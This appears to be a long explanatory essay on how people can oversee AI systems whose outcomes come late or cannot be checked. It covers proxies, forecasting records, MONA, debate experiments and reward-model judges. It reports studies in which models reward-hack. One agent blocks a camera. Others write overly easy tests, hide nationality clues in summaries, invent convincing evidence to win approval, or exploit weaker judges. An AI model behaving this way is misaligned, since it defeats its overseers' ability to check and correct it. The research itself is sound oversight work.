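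If the hospital predicts disease whenever a patient's level is above a single cut-off, a short certificate can prove a minimum error rate for every possible cut-off. For example, the company might claim that 10% of all patients are ill with a level below 40, and another 10% are healthy with a level above 60. A cut-off of 40 or higher misses all the ill patients in the first group, and a cut-off below 40 wrongly flags all the healthy patients in the second, so every cut-off is wrong about at least 10% of patients. The company may have needed a lot of data to find the numbers 40 and 60, but the hospital can check the two percentages with a modest sample.

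Suppose a rule has a separate cut-off for each of d groups of patients. Learning a nearly optimal rule takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d. If the company gives a certificate for each group, the hospital only has to test whether the errors are spread across the groups as the company says, instead of estimating every percentage separately. This test takes about √d examples. With 10,000 groups, √d is 100, although constants and logarithmic factors make the actual number of examples larger. In this protocol the hospital may accept a rule with up to about twice the lowest possible error. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that learning a rule to this looser standard still takes about d examples.

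*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) proves that the verifier in any protocol of this kind needs at least roughly √d patients. The proof compares two situations, each with d kinds of patient. In one, every patient's diagnosis is a fair coin toss, so no rule beats guessing. In the other, each kind of patient is slightly more likely to have one diagnosis than the other, so a good rule can beat guessing. The verifier can't tell these situations apart until it sees two patients of the same kind, because a single patient of each kind looks like a coin toss in both. As with shared birthdays in a classroom, the first repeat takes about √d patients.

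For some families of rules, the prover's help barely reduces the number of examples the verifier needs. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a family in which the right answer is always "yes" and every rule wrongly answers "no" for exactly half of the possible cases. The best rule is the one whose wrong half comes up least often. To check a claim that a rule is best, the verifier must learn so much about how often the cases come up that she needs about as many examples as she would to find the best rule herself.

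A prover can also spare the verifier from collecting data that is harder to get. For a broad class of rules that includes decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues let the prover run experiments on inputs the verifier chooses, while the verifier herself has only random observations. She mixes in experiments whose results she already knows, so a prover that makes up results risks getting caught. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) also covers cases in which both parties can run experiments but the verifier runs far fewer.

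In all these protocols, the verifier needs some fresh examples with known outcomes. A hospital can get them for a diagnosis within weeks. If the rule predicts who will be alive in 20 years, the hospital has to wait 20 years for the outcomes, whether it needs 100 examples or 10,000.

### Delay and decisions with no second attempt

A government that must wait 20 years to see the effect of an education policy can test and correct it only once in that time. A programmer with a one-minute test could in principle test and correct her code 10.5 million times over the same period. Trying the policy in 100 towns at once would give the government a more reliable result after 20 years, but no more chances to correct the policy.

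The answer may also be hard to interpret, because jobs, families and technology change over 20 years too. The government would need similar towns without the policy for comparison, ideally chosen at random. If an AI system had recommended the policy in 2026, people in 2046 could probably learn little from the result about the AI systems they were using by then.

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the Berkeley planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called problems like this wicked, in contrast to tame ones such as a chess puzzle or an equation. A wicked problem has no final test because its solution keeps having consequences. For example, a policy that looks good after 20 years could cause enough harm by year 40 to outweigh its early success.

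"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" also argues that planners can't try out a solution without lasting consequences. A chess player can try out a line of play and take it back, but a city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily undo it. Cities have since torn down freeways, but this didn't give displaced families their old neighbourhoods back.

It seems possible to learn something about such decisions by trial and error. A city can study freeways elsewhere, and a ministry can try a policy in a few schools first. This works as far as the earlier cases resemble the new one, and Rittel and Webber thought every wicked problem was essentially unique. For the gene-drive mosquitoes, the closest earlier cases are probably releases of other species, which differ from the plan in ways that could matter a lot.

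### Proxies for late outcomes

When the outcome is too far in the future, people usually rely on a proxy. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how badly this can go wrong. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. They also knew that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, and many prescribed them hoping to save lives.

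CAST randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, but only after a drug had suppressed most of their irregular beats. The proxy had therefore already improved in everyone who was likely to benefit. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped giving the two drugs early because of the deaths.

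The doctors had measured the irregular beats correctly but were wrong to infer that reducing them with these drugs would prevent deaths. The drugs apparently could cause fatal heart rhythms themselves. Checking the irregular beats more carefully would not have revealed this. An AI system that recommended the drugs on the same evidence would have convinced most cardiologists of the time.

CAST revealed the mistake with about 1,500 patients because death was fairly common among them and the harm appeared within months. If the drugs had killed one extra patient in a million, or had caused extra deaths only after 20 years, the trial would not have revealed the harm.

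Economists have tried to make proxies more reliable by combining several of them. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues use older data to learn how a set of early results predicts the late outcome. They then predict the late outcome for everyone in a new experiment. Their estimate of the late effect is the difference between the average prediction for people who received the treatment and the average for those who didn't.

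They tested the method on a job-training programme in California that already had nine years of employment records. Using only the first 18 months of records, the method would have given a good estimate of the programme's effect on employment over all nine years. The estimate was also more precise than one based directly on the nine-year outcomes, with a standard error 35% smaller.

The method works only if the treatment affects the late outcome entirely through the early results in the index, and if the link between early and late results is the same in the new experiment as in the older data. The first condition did not hold in CAST. An index based on irregular beats would have predicted fewer deaths, because it left out the way the drugs killed people. Adding more measures makes this mistake less likely, but researchers could be sure that nothing is missing only by waiting for the late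 outcome.

An AI system that searches for actions with a high score could make the problem worse. For example, it might propose paying employers to keep trainees for exactly 18 months. The early results would look excellent, and the index would predict a large effect over nine years, but many trainees would lose their jobs in month 19. The index may therefore fail for programmes an AI system chose for their high scores, even if it works well for programmes people designed in good faith.

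### The record of long-range foresight

If an overseer can't wait for the outcome and doesn't trust a proxy, she has to predict the action's consequences. There is little evidence of how well people can do this decades ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to judge, and that the data needed to check others may no longer exist.

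One of the few usable records is a set of forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997, reported in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various national borders would change or regions would secede.

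The researchers used Brier scores, which are the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The researchers compared the forecasters with a simple formula that gives every country the average rate of change for the period. The formula had an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that average beforehand.

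| Forecast | Experts | Non-experts | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The experts on nuclear weapons did well. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% for countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% for those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from non-experts. Expertise made no difference in forecasts about borders, and at 25 years both groups were only slightly better than the formula.

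This is weak evidence against the view that nobody can see 25 years ahead. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that the period was calm. However, the forecasters had to work fast, at about one country a minute, so they might have done better with more time.

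The study can't show whether anyone can judge very small risks. Forecasters had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and 65% of their answers were zero. A forecaster who thought an event had a 1 in 50 chance gave the same answer as one who thought it had a 1 in a million chance.

Whether experts appear to have more foresight about catastrophes than non-experts can depend on a single event that might have gone the other way. In 1997, experts on nuclear weapons put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and non-experts put it at 13%. No war happened, so the experts got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73, where lower is better.

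An overseer also has to compare what would happen with and without an action, and only one of these forecasts can ever be scored. Forecasters' records on events they didn't control are useful, but they don't show how well those forecasters would judge an AI system's plans.

### Direct feedback and safe feedback

A test can be dangerous even if it gives its result within a second. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, calls tasks "unsafe to verify" when the test that would give the clearest answer is too dangerous to run.

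The note describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but it may kill them. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not hold in people.

For some goals, people can move gradually from safe tests to direct ones. The example in the note is an AI system that learns to make money. Developers could first reward it for the value of a pretend portfolio, then for the value of a real one, and finally for raising the value of a whole company by any legal means. Each stage is closer to what the developers want and carries more financial and legal risk. But a company can survive some losses, so it can learn even from the riskiest stage. Vague tasks may eventually get feedback in the same way. A document about company culture is hard to score, but a good one might raise profits.

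Medical treatments are similarly tested in petri dishes, then in animals, then in a few volunteers, and then in thousands of patients. This works because each stage is a reasonable guide to the next and the worst result at each stage is limited. Gene drives can also be tested in stages, first in cages and then perhaps on a remote island, but nobody can undo the last step. The note is about research on making AI systems safe, which may have no direct test that is also safe.

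Sometimes people can change the action instead of the test. Biologists have proposed gene drives that die out after a number of generations, which would be much less dangerous to test in the field than permanent ones. A successful trial would still leave some doubt about a permanent drive, but people might decide they don't need one.

### Approving steps before their consequences are known

Developers may want an AI system to make long-term plans without rewarding it for outcomes, because they can't wait for the results or can't trust their measurements of them. They could instead have an overseer judge each step in advance. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method based on this idea, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

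Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding it, gives earlier actions credit for later rewards. The system can therefore learn to plan, but it can also learn multi-step tricks that no overseer understands. MONA gives each step credit only for its immediate result and for how useful the overseer thinks it will be later, not for any rewards that follow.

One experiment with MONA uses a simple grid world in which the AI system should push a single box into a hole. A camera watches the hole so that the task can end after one box. The system can block the camera with a box and then collect rewards for putting more boxes in the hole. Under ordinary training, it learns to do this because blocking the camera gets credit for the later rewards. With MONA, that move gets credit only if the overseer approves of it, and an overseer who understands the camera's purpose won't.

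The other two experiments use language models. In one, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and it gets a reward if the program passes the tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. In the other, a model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from its summary. The rewards favoured decisions biased by nationality, so under ordinary training the model learned to put hidden clues to the nationality in the summary. With MONA, the systems did not learn the multi-step trick in any of the three settings.

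These results support the basic idea, but the tasks are small. The two language-model tasks have only two steps each, and the researchers designed each setting around a trick they already knew about. It is harder to say what would happen with an agent that takes thousands of steps in a company's computer systems.

MONA also depends on the overseer's foresight. If she doesn't see why a strange-looking step is useful, the system won't learn to take it, even if it would have led to an excellent result. Developers therefore lose some of the benefit of a system that can find plans people wouldn't think of. The loss is smaller than it seems for a policy whose results take 20 years, because developers couldn't have trained the system on those results anyway.

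The more serious problem is that the overseer may approve a step she shouldn't. MONA stops a system from learning tricks that take several steps to set up, but the system can still learn to propose single steps that look better to her than they are. MONA also doesn't prevent mistakes that everyone makes in good faith. For example, a panel of cardiologists in 1985 would probably have approved giving encainide to heart-attack patients with irregular heartbeats.

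Small error rates add up over a long plan. If each of 100 steps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful and still approved by the overseer, the chance that at least one harmful step gets through is about 10%. By the 3/p rule, showing that her error rate is that low would take about 3,000 test steps without a mistake. Someone would have to know the right answer for each step, so for now researchers can measure an overseer's judgment only on tasks where they know the answers and she doesn't.

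## Controlled experiments with judges who cannot do the task

A judge's oversight is easiest to measure on questions that the researcher can answer but the judge can't. The researcher gives the judge a question and some help, often from an AI system that argues for one answer, and compares the judge's verdict with the answer key. The judge may lack information, such as a text that only the helper can read, or skill, as when a small language model checks a larger one's mathematics. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the AI system's ability lies between the judge's and that of the experts who supplied the answer key.

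### One question, from the story to the score

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. They used only questions from QuALITY, a reading test, that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. For each question, they offered the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

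1. The judge reads the question and both answers and says how likely each one is. She nearly always starts close to 50–50, because the stories are fiction and she can't guess from general knowledge.
2. Two debaters who have read the story each defend one answer. They write their opening statements without seeing each other's. A turn has a limit of 750 characters, of which 250 can be quotations that the software marks as genuine.
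3. The judge comments, updates her probabilities, and either stops or pays a small penalty for another round.
4. When she stops, she learns the correct answer and scores $\log_2 p - 0.05t$, where p is the probability she gave to that answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue.

A judge who stops immediately at 50–50 scores −1. One who continues twice and stops at 80% scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42 if she favoured the right answer and −2.32 − 0.10 = −2.42 if she favoured the wrong one. Someone who is 80% sure gets the best average score by saying 80%, so judges have no reason to exaggerate their confidence.

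In other sessions, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Nineteen people, most of them competitive debaters, took turns in all the roles. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 sessions with one adviser. In debates, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average.

An adviser defending the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes judges made with a single adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge failed to get key evidence from them. An opposing adviser would have had good reason to quote that evidence.

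When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, adding a second debater made no difference to the judges' accuracy. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended the right one. An overseer who does well against GPT-4 may therefore still be fooled by a model that is better at deceiving people.

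*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story with better AI debaters, and this time debate helped.

| Experiment | Judges | Helpers | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
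| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI systems | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the helpers more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. With one adviser, this made an AI judge less accurate, because the wrong side gained more than the right side. With two debaters, the right side gained more and the judge became more accurate. For debate to work as oversight of much stronger systems, this second pattern must hold for them too.

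### When nothing is hidden from the judge

A genuine quotation is unusually good evidence because a judge who can't read the story can still trust the quoted sentence. Many real tasks offer no such evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with 128 questions per task.

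Debate beat the single adviser on every task. But it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Even then, a judge who read the text herself did at least as well. On the other tasks the results were mixed, and most weaker judges gained little or nothing. Some of the benefit in the story experiments probably came from finding the relevant passage rather than from better reasoning about it.

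The single adviser is also a weak baseline for debate, because it is wrong half of the time by design. A judge who accepted everything from a real adviser that was right 95% of the time would be right 95% of the time too, more often than in any of the debates above. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the adviser choose its own answer. The judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices, so her approval was almost useless for telling them apart. When the adviser faced an opponent, she caught many more of the wrong choices and accepted slightly fewer of the right ones.

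Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when adding a critic helps a weak judge. One AI system solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that equally weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The judge also accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

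In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. If the critic named an input that would break the program, for example, the judge could work through it. In the other two pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also had the most capable models. A single critique provided most of the gain, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

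### Judges who already have an opinion

An overseer may have firm and mistaken beliefs about a real question, which is unlikely with an obscure science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, had people judge factual claims about COVID-19 before and after either a debate between AI systems or a session with a single AI adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Among people whose beliefs were close to the scientific mainstream, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with the single adviser, so some of them gave up correct answers.

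Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They arranged for about half of the 507 participants to start with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft never existed. Each participant judged one question. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy stayed about the same with one adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

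About half of the improvement after debate could come from judges merely doubting themselves, because a judge who gave up her opinion and tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is small enough that 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. But a second group, who read a debate before discussing it with others, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. Together, the two groups were right about 61% of the time, which is hard to attribute to luck.

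Judges' confidence was a useful sign of whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time. An overseer could act on these verdicts and send the rest for further review, although about a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

Results for AI judges were much less consistent. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance. The stronger judges already knew most of the answers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would handle questions they couldn't answer alone. Gemma's result is more worrying, because after reading the debates it did no better than chance on questions it had mostly got right on its own.

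### Training for a judge's approval

In the experiments so far, no helper had been trained to persuade its judge. AI companies do train their systems on people's approval, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate some outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI system learns to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the system may learn to give more answers like those.

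*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved of their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often.

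| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and still passed the few simple tests evaluators tried. Evaluators spent slightly longer on its programs than on those it wrote before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

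These figures are now disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments, reran it and found no support for the original claims. They have not published corrected versions of the other two. In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they say they do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

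If the critics are right, the experiments may still show that people can miss the errors of a model that has learned to exploit a bad reward, but they would not show that ordinary training produces such a model. Even without any bugs, the programming experiment would be weak evidence about ordinary training, because rewarding a model for passing the two easiest tests does little to train it to write programs that pass the harder ones.

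Two experiments from 2026 show a similar effect with AI judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models to win another model's approval for their solutions to school mathematics problems. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge, but approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In the worst pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 62% to nearly all, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 2%.

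The mistakes could be very simple. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model did every step correctly until it added these up to 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the solution.

Some of the lack of progress had nothing to do with the judges. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the larger model improved by 5 percentage points, but the smaller one still made no clear gain. The smaller model's collapse to 2% was related to the judges, because its accuracy stayed at about a third when correct answers were rewarded.

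In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model related to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the model was trained only for the judge's approval, approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

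Peak accuracy was slightly higher with the critic (74.7%) than without it (72.6%), compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. It matters more that accuracy with the critic held up after the peak, because developers who have no answer key can't see the peak and so don't know when to stop training.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. A 150-word limit stopped this but also left honest critics less room to explain a complicated mistake.

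### What persuasion shows about judging truth

An AI system trained for approval may become more persuasive, and AI systems already persuade people very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the human experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. They were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real charity donations.

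These experiments measured how much people changed their minds or donated, not whether their beliefs became more accurate. A persuasive system that argues for a true claim makes its listeners more accurate. The results therefore leave open whether people can judge a debate between two equally persuasive AI systems. They do show a problem for an overseer who hears only one system, because her feeling convinced is little evidence that the system is right. They also suggest that a human expert would often be a poor opponent for an AI debater.

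The AI systems' advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system that had to write at human speed and length. A limit on length might therefore protect judges here too, with the same harm to honest explanations as in the mathematics experiment.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A weak supervisor can also train a stronger model by labeling examples for it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a small model label examples, sometimes incorrectly, and trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model usually performed better than the small one, even though it could have learned to copy the mistakes.

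"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measures how much of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's potential the student recovers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% after training on correct labels, a student that reaches 70% with the teacher's labels has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was trained with a GPT-2-level teacher and an extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers.

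The likely explanation is that the strong model already had most of the ability it needed, and the labels only had to indicate which task to do. This may work less well with human supervisors. A large model can treat a small model's mistakes as noise, but large models learn from human writing and may easily predict and copy the mistakes people make.

Jiaxin Wen, who led the disputed RLHF study, and colleagues removed the supervisor altogether in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Their method searches for labels that are consistent with one another according to the model, then trains the model on them. On several standard tests, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. But consistent labels can still be wrong, and the researchers knew that theirs were mostly right only because they had an answer key.

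### From known answers to unknown ones

Every accuracy figure in these experiments depends on an answer key, even when the method under test doesn't use one. Kenton and colleagues kept the answers out of their 2026 debate training but needed them to check that the judge remained accurate. On a task without known answers, developers could have seen the critic winning almost every time, but they would have had trouble telling whether it was misleading the judge or the solutions were wrong.

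The need for an answer key also limits which questions researchers can use. For the story experiments, they dropped questions on which careful readers disagreed. Suppose half of an overseer's real questions are like the ones they kept, and with debate she answers 88% of those correctly. The other half have no decisive evidence to quote, and she answers 50% of those correctly. Her overall accuracy is then 69%, but researchers who could test her only on the first half would still measure 88%.

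If judges stayed accurate on many kinds of task as the gap in ability between them and their helpers grew, that would be some reason to expect them to stay accurate just beyond the largest gap tested. The evidence for such a trend is mixed. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate in the 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, though the effect was modest in Kenton's.

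*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) fits curves to the results of four games between weaker overseers and stronger AI systems. It measures skill in Elo ratings, the scale on which a chess player rated 400 points above her opponent scores about 91%. The paper then estimates how often oversight would succeed if done in steps, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. With a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate is 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. If the curves are roughly right, the rate falls further for stronger systems.

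It is unclear whether a judge's performance depends more on its own skill or on the gap between its skill and the AI system's. Many researchers expect judges to do worse as AI systems become more capable relative to them. In two comparisons that Wang planned in advance, however, the model that was further below its judge in skill fooled it faster, not slower. How thoroughly a model fooled its judge seemed to depend more on the judge's initial skill. With only 12 pairings, Wang couldn't separate the two explanations. If the judge's own skill matters most, human overseers may do better than the gap suggests, because their skill doesn't fall as AI systems improve.

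Understanding why a method works would support extrapolation better than a trend alone. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking before deployment that the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and that the judge verifies what the critic says. Researchers can observe the judge's verification directly on any task, but comparing the critic with the judge again requires known answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has the same difficulty. Its guarantees for a person who questions one AI system depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates have to be supplied for each application, and measuring them requires claims already known to be true or false.

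Breaking a hard task into parts may help if people can judge each part reliably. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current methods assume that one person can judge every part clearly and correctly, but experts will still disagree about some parts of hard research tasks. One example is judging how far the results of an experiment on one AI model apply to another. The method can still be useful when such parts are hard to judge, as long as they are easier to judge than the whole task, but nobody knows how often they are.

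Extrapolating from test results is less reliable if an AI system behaves differently when it recognises a test. An overseer can mix questions with known answers into real work and score the system on them, but the score measures its honesty on the other questions only if it can't tell the two kinds apart. A system that has much more knowledge than the overseer may recognise which questions people have already settled.

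Researchers could get closer to the real problem by testing judges on questions that nobody can answer yet but somebody soon will. Judges could watch AI systems debate whether a published experiment will replicate, record their verdicts, and wait for the replication. Neither the AI systems nor the researchers would know the answers in advance, so nobody could tune the method to them. This approach still doesn't cover the foundation choosing among forty grant proposals. An experiment could show that debate brings the foundation's reviewers closer to agreement, but they might agree on the wrong five proposals.

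## Studies of judgment where there is no answer key

Suppose the foundation's reviewers prefer a malaria vaccine to a dictionary of a dying language. They might be wrong about what each project would achieve, or they might undervalue languages. Evidence could in principle show what each project would achieve, but it is unclear what could show how much a dictionary matters.

### What "correct" can mean

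People say a question has no ground truth in three different situations, and a correct answer means something different in each.

Some questions have a correct answer that nobody can check. A person answering a survey has a real opinion that the surveyor can't see, and a burnt letter contained specific words that can no longer be read. An answer to such a question is still correct if it matches the fact, so an AI system could be right while every human reviewer is wrong, and nobody would find out.

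Sometimes the fact that would settle a question, such as how many people malaria kills in 2060, will exist only later. A plain prediction is correct if it comes true, but a probability is harder to assess, because an event with a 10% chance does sometimes happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events she rates at 10% happen, and checking this takes many outcomes.

Finally, some questions may have no correct answer beyond what people would judge after careful thought. Whether a poem is moving may be one such question, and so may some questions of value, although philosophers disagree about which ones. A hasty answer can still be wrong, because the correct answer is the one people would give after reading carefully, learning the relevant facts and hearing objections. If people still disagree after doing all this, there may be no single correct answer.

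For questions where people's considered judgment is the standard, an AI system can't be right while everyone's judgment is wrong, so its greater ability threatens oversight less. But AI systems already persuade people better than professionals do. A persuasive system could change the judgments that serve as the standard, and no later outcome would reveal the change.

### How often expert reviewers agree

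The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, have twice measured how much their reviewers agree. Each time, they sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report on a larger 2021 version in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

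| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| One committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but a different committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 figures count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

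Many of the disputed papers in 2021 were borderline. If near misses count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16%. In 24 cases, however, two unanimous committees reached opposite decisions. The organisers later showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written. Reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of the replies, stood by the original decision in 45%, and sided with the other committee in only 7%. Some disputes did have an answer, because one committee had found an incorrect proof or earlier work that the other had missed.

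The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. The two committees' average scores correlated at between 0.55 and 0.59 in the two experiments. If a foundation that funds five proposals out of forty had two panels score them with a similar correlation, and the scores followed a bell curve, the panels would share only about two of their top five.

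Cortes and Lawrence estimated where the variation in scores comes from by splitting each score into a part shared by all reviewers of the paper, a part for how generous the reviewer is in general, and a part for the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After they corrected for generosity, about half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

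Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. This is limited evidence against the reviewers, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and citations are only a proxy for quality. Among rejected papers, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones.

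### AI models as judges of research proposals

A research proposal is harder to judge than a finished paper because it has no results yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether AI models can predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each set of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues used these scores to select 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. A model gets a pair right if it prefers the same proposal as that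 researcher.

The estimate of how well people would do came from the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in her discussion. They favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The models ranged from about 41% to 60%. Coin tosses would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so even the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was barely above chance. It scored 48% when it used little reasoning and 60% when it used the most.

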